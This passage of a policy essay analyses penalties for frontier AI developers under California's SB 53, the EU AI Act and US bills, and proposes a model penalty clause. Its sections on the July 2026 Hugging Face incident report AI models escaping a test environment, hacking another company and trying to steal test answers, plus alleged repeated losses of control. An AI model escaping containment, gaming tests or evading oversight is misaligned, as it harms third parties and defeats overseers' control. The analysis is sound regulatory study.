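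Two disputes remain, one over what the framework meant and one over how autonomous the model was. On the first, Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release. On the second, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, an outsider could not easily check whether the model's autonomy was below the threshold.

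A court would have to decide who benefits from an unclear framework. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they also tend to read penal laws narrowly, which would favour OpenAI. The good-faith exception would not resolve this. It covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework, so OpenAI could have described its compliance honestly and still have broken the law.

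The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. If the office sued and won, the penalty might be $1 million for the release and another $1 million if a court also found a misleading statement. Nolan suggested that the total could reach millions of dollars depending on how long the breach lasted, but SB 53 has no rule that treats each day as a separate violation.

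Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the legal duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The complaint shows that a volunteer group could compare a release with a written promise within days and force the company to explain itself in public. But a lawyer at another developer who read about the case would probably advise that developer to qualify its promises more carefully.

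### A break-in that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards removed. The models were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to a letter to OpenAI from the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI announced it on 21 July and called it an unprecedented cyber incident.

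Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the company had no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone about the event, because it did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the committee's definitions help to explain why this event was not one of them.

| What a developer must report | Why the July incident did not clearly qualify |
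|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The definition involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one was reported hurt |
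| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | The closest match, but a test meant to provoke such deception does not count |

It is debatable whether the fourth category applies. The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI's staff, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply. But the state would still have to show that the models used deception and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

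The amendment that limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm may have mattered here. The limit is odd from a safety point of view. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes because both can reveal the same fault. Similarly, a regulator can learn as much from a model that escapes and hurts nobody as from one that escapes and does serious damage.

Constantin (2026), citing Politico in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, wrote that the incident fell outside both the disclosure rules and the enforcement rules. The claim about enforcement may be too broad. SB 53 requires developers to explain in a framework how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised specific controls on such tests in its framework and then ignored them, the state could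 at least have argued that this was a breach. Its chance of winning would again depend on how precisely OpenAI had worded the promise.

Raising SB 53's maximum to $1 billion would not have made this incident reportable. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to Constantin, so the gap was not limited to one company. OpenAI itself later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

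### What state attorneys general did

Iowa and the 14 other states sent their letter to OpenAI on 3 August. They asked the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could do so safely. The attorneys general cited possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy laws. None was from California, New York or Illinois, so they had no frontier law like those states' to invoke.

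California opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Bonta sued on 16 November. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

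OpenAI responded that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

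The older laws may expose OpenAI to heavier penalties than SB 53 does. California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each customer OpenAI misled, the maximum would reach SB 53's $1 million with 400 customers and $2.5 billion with a million. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Such an order could matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

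Still, these laws are a poor substitute for a clear duty to assess risk. They don't specify in advance what tests a developer must run or when an escape becomes reportable. The state must persuade a court that conduct it never specifically prohibited was deceptive, unfair or a public nuisance, and it usually acts after something has gone wrong.

Investigators can also have trouble getting the facts. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to give details about the full set of incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the state is right, the dispute shows another weakness in SB 53's penalty clause, because none of the four breaches it lists covers giving investigators an incomplete answer. The state can enforce a subpoena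 in other ways, but they require separate court action.

### The EU's preference for compliance dialogues

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn. It describes informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, as its "first tool of choice". Its staff use them to discuss how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risks and to ask for improvements. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says that the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify after August 2026, and that the office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

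In an account of the new powers published after they took effect, Wilson Sonsini mentioned no formal case against a model provider and called the office's approach difficult to predict. The absence of a case so soon would mean little, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. The office could also be pressing a developer for documents without announcing it.

Dialogues have an advantage when nobody agrees on what a good assessment looks like. A developer can show the office a weak test, learn why it is weak and fix it, with less fear that the admission will lead straight to a fine. The Commission can also make a provider's commitments legally binding, which would turn a vague statement in a developer's framework into a duty with an agreed meaning. The American laws cannot do this.

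However, other developers may not learn of a private conversation. American paper mills responded to their neighbours' fines but not to formal notices, and a private conversation gives competitors even less reason to change. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings. This is plausible, but Christoph offers no measurements, and the argument supports public steps more than private ones.

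Staffing will affect how much the office can learn from the dialogues. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has also said that it will place more trust in companies that signed its voluntary code of practice, while others can expect more requests for information. Most of the leading developers have signed, but Meta has not. Trusting signatories more saves scarce staff time, but a company can sign with almost no effort. If the office scrutinizes signatories less and doesn't check a sample of their work, it could be less likely to catch a cosmetic assessment by the companies that matter most.

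### The defence of modest fines

Supporters of modest fines can argue that an official finding of a violation harms a company's reputation, and that this harm matters far more than the fine. The Florida complaint put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so a scandal that reduced it by 0.1% would cost investors about $850 million, or 850 times California's maximum fine. A finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might also frighten large customers.

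That could well be true of a serious, proven breach. It is less convincing for cosmetic assessments, because customers can't react to them until somebody exposes them. A maximum penalty of $1 million gives an Attorney General with limited staff little reason to spend years trying to do so. The July break-in brought OpenAI a great deal of bad publicity, but it was an attack on another company, which is much more visible than a flaw in a safety report.

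Legal uncertainty is a better argument against much larger fines. The standards for a good AI safety assessment are still unsettled, and a developer could lose a case over an honest reading of its own framework. Suppose a specific promise carries a 10% chance that a court will later find a breach. With a $1 million fine, keeping the promise in the framework has an expected cost of $100,000. With a $720 million fine, the expected cost is $72 million, and the company's lawyers would almost certainly remove the promise. Under a law that enforces only a developer's own promises, a much larger fine could therefore lead developers to make fewer specific promises.

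This argument is weaker against the EU's fine, because a provider that deletes a promise from its framework or makes it vague still has to assess and reduce systemic risks. An American legislature that wanted larger fines could avoid the problem in the same way, by first setting some duties that developers cannot write themselves. Until it does, a modest fine is easier to defend for breaking a self-written promise than for hiding an incident, where the duty to report is clear and the developer knows the facts.

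The modest laws also passed. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing its tougher predecessor. A law with small fines can start a record that legislators later use to write a better law. That record includes the unredacted documents that developers must keep and the reasons they give for changing their frameworks. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's main definitions.

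Published promises can also support cases under other laws. The California suit alleges that OpenAI deceived people with its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. SB 53 requires large developers to keep making such statements, so they can't avoid these suits by saying nothing. A disclosure law with a $1 million fine may therefore have some of its effect by supplying evidence for cases under a consumer protection law with much larger penalties.

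From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known loss of control of 2026, because the state decided that it did not meet the threshold. That omission would make the record less useful.

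## Choosing stronger sanctions for frontier developers

California's frontier law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is less than the hypothetical developer saves by doing cosmetic work. Legislators who want a stronger deterrent can raise the fine or authorize other penalties, such as delaying a model's release, cutting off the developer's access to chips, or holding executives personally responsible for what the company reports.

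### Fines based on the cost of training

SB 1047, the Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, tied its largest penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, with the cost calculated at average market prices for cloud computing.

A fine based on training cost suits a developer with few sales. A start-up that has spent $200 million on training but earned nothing would owe nothing if fines were purely a percentage of turnover, while SB 1047 could have cost it $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation. But training cost is a poor guide to what a model earns or how much harm it can do, and the maximum fine for an equally capable model falls as computing gets cheaper.

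SB 1047 also allowed these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that faked its assessment would not have owed them if no such harm or threat resulted. Without that condition, a $20 million fine would deter the $600 million developer from cosmetic work if the chance of punishment were above 19%, and a $60 million fine would do so if it were above about 6%.

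### A minimum of $1 million a day

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused or released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

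The minimum fine of $1 million a day would probably not hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says it would. It is about 1.5% of ChatGPT's reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or about $66 million a day. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose much more. For a small developer, the minimum is too high, because handing over a file ten days late would mean a fine of at least $10 million, whatever the reason.

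The bill requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. A developer that cooperated could still release a model with alarming test results. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model internally.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to the wtfvote.us tracker page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

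### What a delay costs

A government can also stop a developer from earning money until the developer has done the required work. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on computing to train a new model that would earn $2 million a day.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Equivalent in days of the model's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1m | Half a day |
| SB 1047, first violation | Up to $20m | 10 |
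| SB 1047, later violation | Up to $60m | 30 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal minimum, for 60 days | $60m | 30 |
| 60-day hold before release | $120m | 60 |

The hold costs 120 times as much as California's fine. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal minimum penalty, a developer that illegally released its model for 60 days would pay $60 million but earn $120 million.

The $120 million overstates the loss somewhat, because the developer also saves the cost of running the model and some customers will buy later. The figure may understate the loss if a rival releases a similar model during the hold. The cost of a hold rises with the value of the model without anyone having to calculate or collect it.

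### Why a hold makes cosmetic work easier to catch

To fine a developer for a cosmetic assessment, an authority has to choose that assessment for inspection, recognise that it is weak, and win the case. If it inspects 20% of assessments, recognises half of the weak ones and wins half of its cases, the chance of punishment is:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

This is the 5% chance of punishment used for the invented developer throughout. With a hold, every developer must submit its assessment to the authority before it can sell anything. The authority inspects every assessment, and the developer has to prove its case. Catching a cosmetic assessment then depends only on whether inspectors recognise weak work, so the same inspectors would stop 50% of cosmetic assessments instead of punishing 5%.

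A hold can also remove the developer's reason to rush. Suppose a real assessment takes 45 days longer than cosmetic work. At $2 million a day, the delay adds $90 million to its $4 million cost. With a 5% chance of punishment, the fine needed to make it worthwhile would be:

($94m − $0.2m) / 0.05 = $1,876m

If the law instead makes every new model wait 60 days, developers can do the testing during the wait. Careful and careless developers both lose $120 million in sales, and a real assessment again costs only $3.8 million more than a cosmetic one. If a rejected assessment adds another 60 days, real assessment becomes cheaper once the authority rejects cosmetic work only about 3.2 percentage points more often than real work ($3.8 million divided by $120 million).

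A hold on releases only delays them unless the authority can tell careful developers from careless ones. Because the hold applies to every developer, it also burdens the careful ones and keeps useful products from their customers, so it should last no longer than a good assessment takes.

### Proposals to block a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for powers of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November that outlines principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and other outside evaluators would work inside the companies with almost the same access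 as employees.

The government could then block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) called the combined effect close to a licence to train. Amodei had proposed a narrower version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing AI models to aircraft. His version would let a government block or reverse a release over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three.

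Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives its length as 60 to 90 days. Unlike the hold in the example, this wait would let the developer sell the model in the meantime. It would slow the developer's research and give evaluators time to look for problems that a later model might inherit.

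Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill whose text is dated 22 July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model, so the developer could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly.

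That power is too narrow to deter cosmetic work because the Secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, which a weak assessment is unlikely to produce. The FRONTIER Act caps fines for ordinary breaches at $1 million per violation, as California does, but it counts each day as a separate violation. A framework that stayed defective for 180 days could bring fines of up to $180 million. The bill would also require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

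Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed.

The EU's existing power to withdraw a model is harder to use than a hold because customers will already have built products on the model. Withdrawal also has no effect on copies that people have downloaded.

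### Making chips conditional on compliance

An authority could act even earlier by limiting access to the chips used for training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that only developers that accepted oversight could assemble the large numbers of advanced chips needed for frontier training. At first, developers would have to notify the government before a large training run. As risks grew, they would also have to submit a risk assessment and get approval.

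Chips are easier to monitor than safety work because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies. Belfield noted that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. An auditor could check for unreported training runs by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for such a run.

This sanction could work against a developer that is judgment-proof or, like Clearview AI, has no local assets to seize. It would have little immediate effect on a company that already owns enough chips, unless the government can also shut down its data centres. It would also become less effective if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with far less computing power, as Belfield acknowledged. It is much too severe for filing a form late and is best reserved for developers that defy other orders.

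Belfield would extend the idea to countries, letting them import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. No such agency exists, and the system would take years at least to set up.

### What happened when executives had to sign

Managers may accept a corporate fine that shareholders will pay, but hesitate to sign a false statement in their own names. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each public company in the United States to certify its financial reports. The act made it a crime to knowingly sign a false certificate, with a sentence of up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful.

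The evidence on whether signatures work is mixed. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examines the first round of certifications, which American regulators ordered in the summer of 2002. Share prices hardly reacted, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. But signing a certificate could still make executives more careful.

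Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Auditors find these decisions harder to challenge. The study can't isolate the effect of the signatures, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and the scandals had made everyone more cautious.

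Convictions are also hard to win. Richard Scrushy of the health company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after the defence argued that subordinates had hidden it from him.

An AI law could make ignorance a weaker defence by having executives certify specific facts instead of a general belief that the model is safe. A useful certificate might say that the company ran every test in its plan, list the results that would have stopped the release, and name the staff who objected. The signatory should also describe how they checked these facts. A false statement of fact would be easier to prove than a false opinion about risk.

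The FRONTIER Act would require the lead assessor of a developer to sign a certification that the report was accurate, omitted nothing material and came from a qualified team without conflicts of interest. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Illinois's audit law has no comparable sanction. The FRONTIER Act would also shield licensed assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent.

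### Who benefits from tougher rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen).

A $4 million assessment equals 0.7% of revenue for a developer with $600 million in revenue and 20% for a start-up with $20 million. A hold is also more dangerous to a start-up with three months of cash than to a company with enough cash to wait.

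A law can avoid most of that cost by exempting small companies. In the FRONTIER Act, the licensed assessments apply only to developers that had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years. An exemption leaves some risk uncovered, because small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

In October, Sacks objected to a bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. That part of the disagreement is about the threshold, which legislators can change. They could also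 add a revenue test so that falling computing costs would not gradually bring ordinary start-ups under the law.

Sacks has also told the labs that they can slow down on their own. In September he told Amodei to go ahead and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as quoted by Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. A developer that waits alone gives its rivals a lead, so it is consistent for a company to accept a long wait only if its competitors must wait too, though a company that wanted to slow its competitors down would say the same thing.

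### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law. The company wanted it to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin reported that OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover a model that deceived its own developer or sabotaged safety research without touching anyone else's systems.

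Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, on OpenAI's possible motives. Kimura said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the first point itself in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often could not. Kimura's own company might also sell more under stricter rules.

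If the new duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53's do, they would at first give large developers little protection from smaller competitors. OpenAI's motives matter less than whether the change would work. Monitoring could reveal incidents that the present law misses, but neither news account mentions a request for a higher fine. If the maximum fine stayed at $1 million, a developer could still save money by monitoring badly.

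The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published broader advice in November in *Trust but Verify* (2026). It recommends that California strengthen the system for outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also raises the question of how detailed safety frameworks should be, which determines how easily the state can prove a breach. The report treats SB 53 as a first step whose main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

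That approach comes from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested the month he vetoed SB 1047. The approach makes sense when nobody knows which tests work, but it depends on developers producing honest evidence, and a weak penalty for cosmetic work makes that less likely. Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the result. One works at Anthropic, an adviser works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the California office that receives incident reports.

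### Relocation, mistakes and empty threats

A developer could respond to a strict law by moving its researchers or data centres elsewhere. Moving makes it easier to avoid a ban on training than a ban on selling unassessed models, which would apply wherever the company trained them. The company could escape the sales ban only by giving up the market, and that prospect is a stronger deterrent when the market is the United States or the EU than when it is a single small state. To address the risk that China would overtake a slower America, Amodei proposes combining regulation with tighter controls on chips and on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights.

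Congress could also weaken the states' power to act. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A company that disliked a state's penalties would then not need to move. Parekh reported that Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas.

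Regulators will sometimes block safe models. Amodei conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. A mistaken 60-day hold would cost the developer in the example $120 million, and a useful medical or security tool might reach people two months late. Written reasons, a deadline for the decision and a fast appeal would reduce the harm from such mistakes. The FRONTIER Act requires each emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it and to describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the regulator misses its deadline because the developer withheld records, the model should not be approved automatically.

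A very harsh sanction may also never be used. If millions of people and many hospitals rely on a model, a government will hesitate to withdraw it over a poor assessment, and the developer will know that. Becker hinted that juries hesitate in the same way when a punishment is severe. Blocking the release of a new model is a more believable threat because nobody depends on it yet. If a model is already on sale, an authority could restrict its riskiest functions or delay the developer's next model.

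### A model penalty clause

The following clause is for developers large enough to fall under the state frontier laws. It is designed for a law that sets minimum standards for assessments and requires a test plan before testing starts. "Turnover" means the whole corporate group's turnover.

1. **Missing.** A developer may not sell a model until it has filed the required assessment. If it does so anyway, it pays one and a half times what the model earns each day until it files. If it defies an order to stop, the authority can bar it from buying or renting more advanced chips.
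2. **Late.** A developer that misses any other filing deadline pays 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. If the filing is incomplete, the charge covers the days since it arrived as well.
3. **False.** A developer that makes a statement it knows to be false, or has no reasonable grounds to believe, pays up to 10% of its annual turnover or 30% of the model's training cost, whichever is higher. An executive who knowingly certified the statement pays a personal fine and may not certify another for five years.
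4. **Shallow.** If an assessment could not have found a serious fault, the authority appoints another evaluator at the developer's expense and holds the model for at least 60 days, until the evaluator has finished. If the model is already on sale, the authority can restrict its untested functions and hold the developer's next model instead. A developer that secretly departed from its test plan also pays a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover.
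5. **Concealed.** A developer that hides a serious incident or test result pays up to the same maximum as for a false statement, however long it stayed silent. It may not release another model until an independent team has reviewed its safety work. If it reports the problem promptly, before anyone else does, the fine falls by at least 90% and the ban does not apply.

The authority can easily see that an assessment is missing, so the sanction only has to make selling a model without one unprofitable. A developer whose model earns $2 million a day would be fined $3 million for each day it sells the model without an assessment. The chip ban is for developers that refuse to pay.

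Late documents are just as visible but usually do less damage, so a modest daily charge is enough. A charge of 1% of average daily turnover is about $16,000 a day for a company with $600 million in annual turnover, and about $660,000 a day for one with $24 billion.

False statements need a much larger fine because the authority will miss many of them. The $600 million developer could be fined up to $60 million, which would outweigh a $3.8 million saving if the chance of punishment were above about 6%. The alternative based on training cost covers developers with few sales. Honest mistakes made on reasonable grounds carry no fine, because developers would otherwise publish as little as they could.

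A hold suits shallow assessments because experts will disagree about what is adequate. A developer that made an honest mistake loses time and has to repeat the work, but does not face a ruinous fine. The 60-day minimum keeps the developer from gaining anything by rushing the new tests, and the authority chooses the evaluator so the developer can't pick a lenient one.

The fine for concealment needs to be heavy, with a large discount for confession, because the authority may have no other way to learn what happened. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $60 million fine, a developer that stays silent faces an expected fine of $12 million, while one that reports pays at most $6 million. Even if disclosure also led to $5 million in damages, reporting would cost at most $11 million, compared with an expected $13 million for silence. The fine does not grow by the day, because that would discourage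 late confessions.
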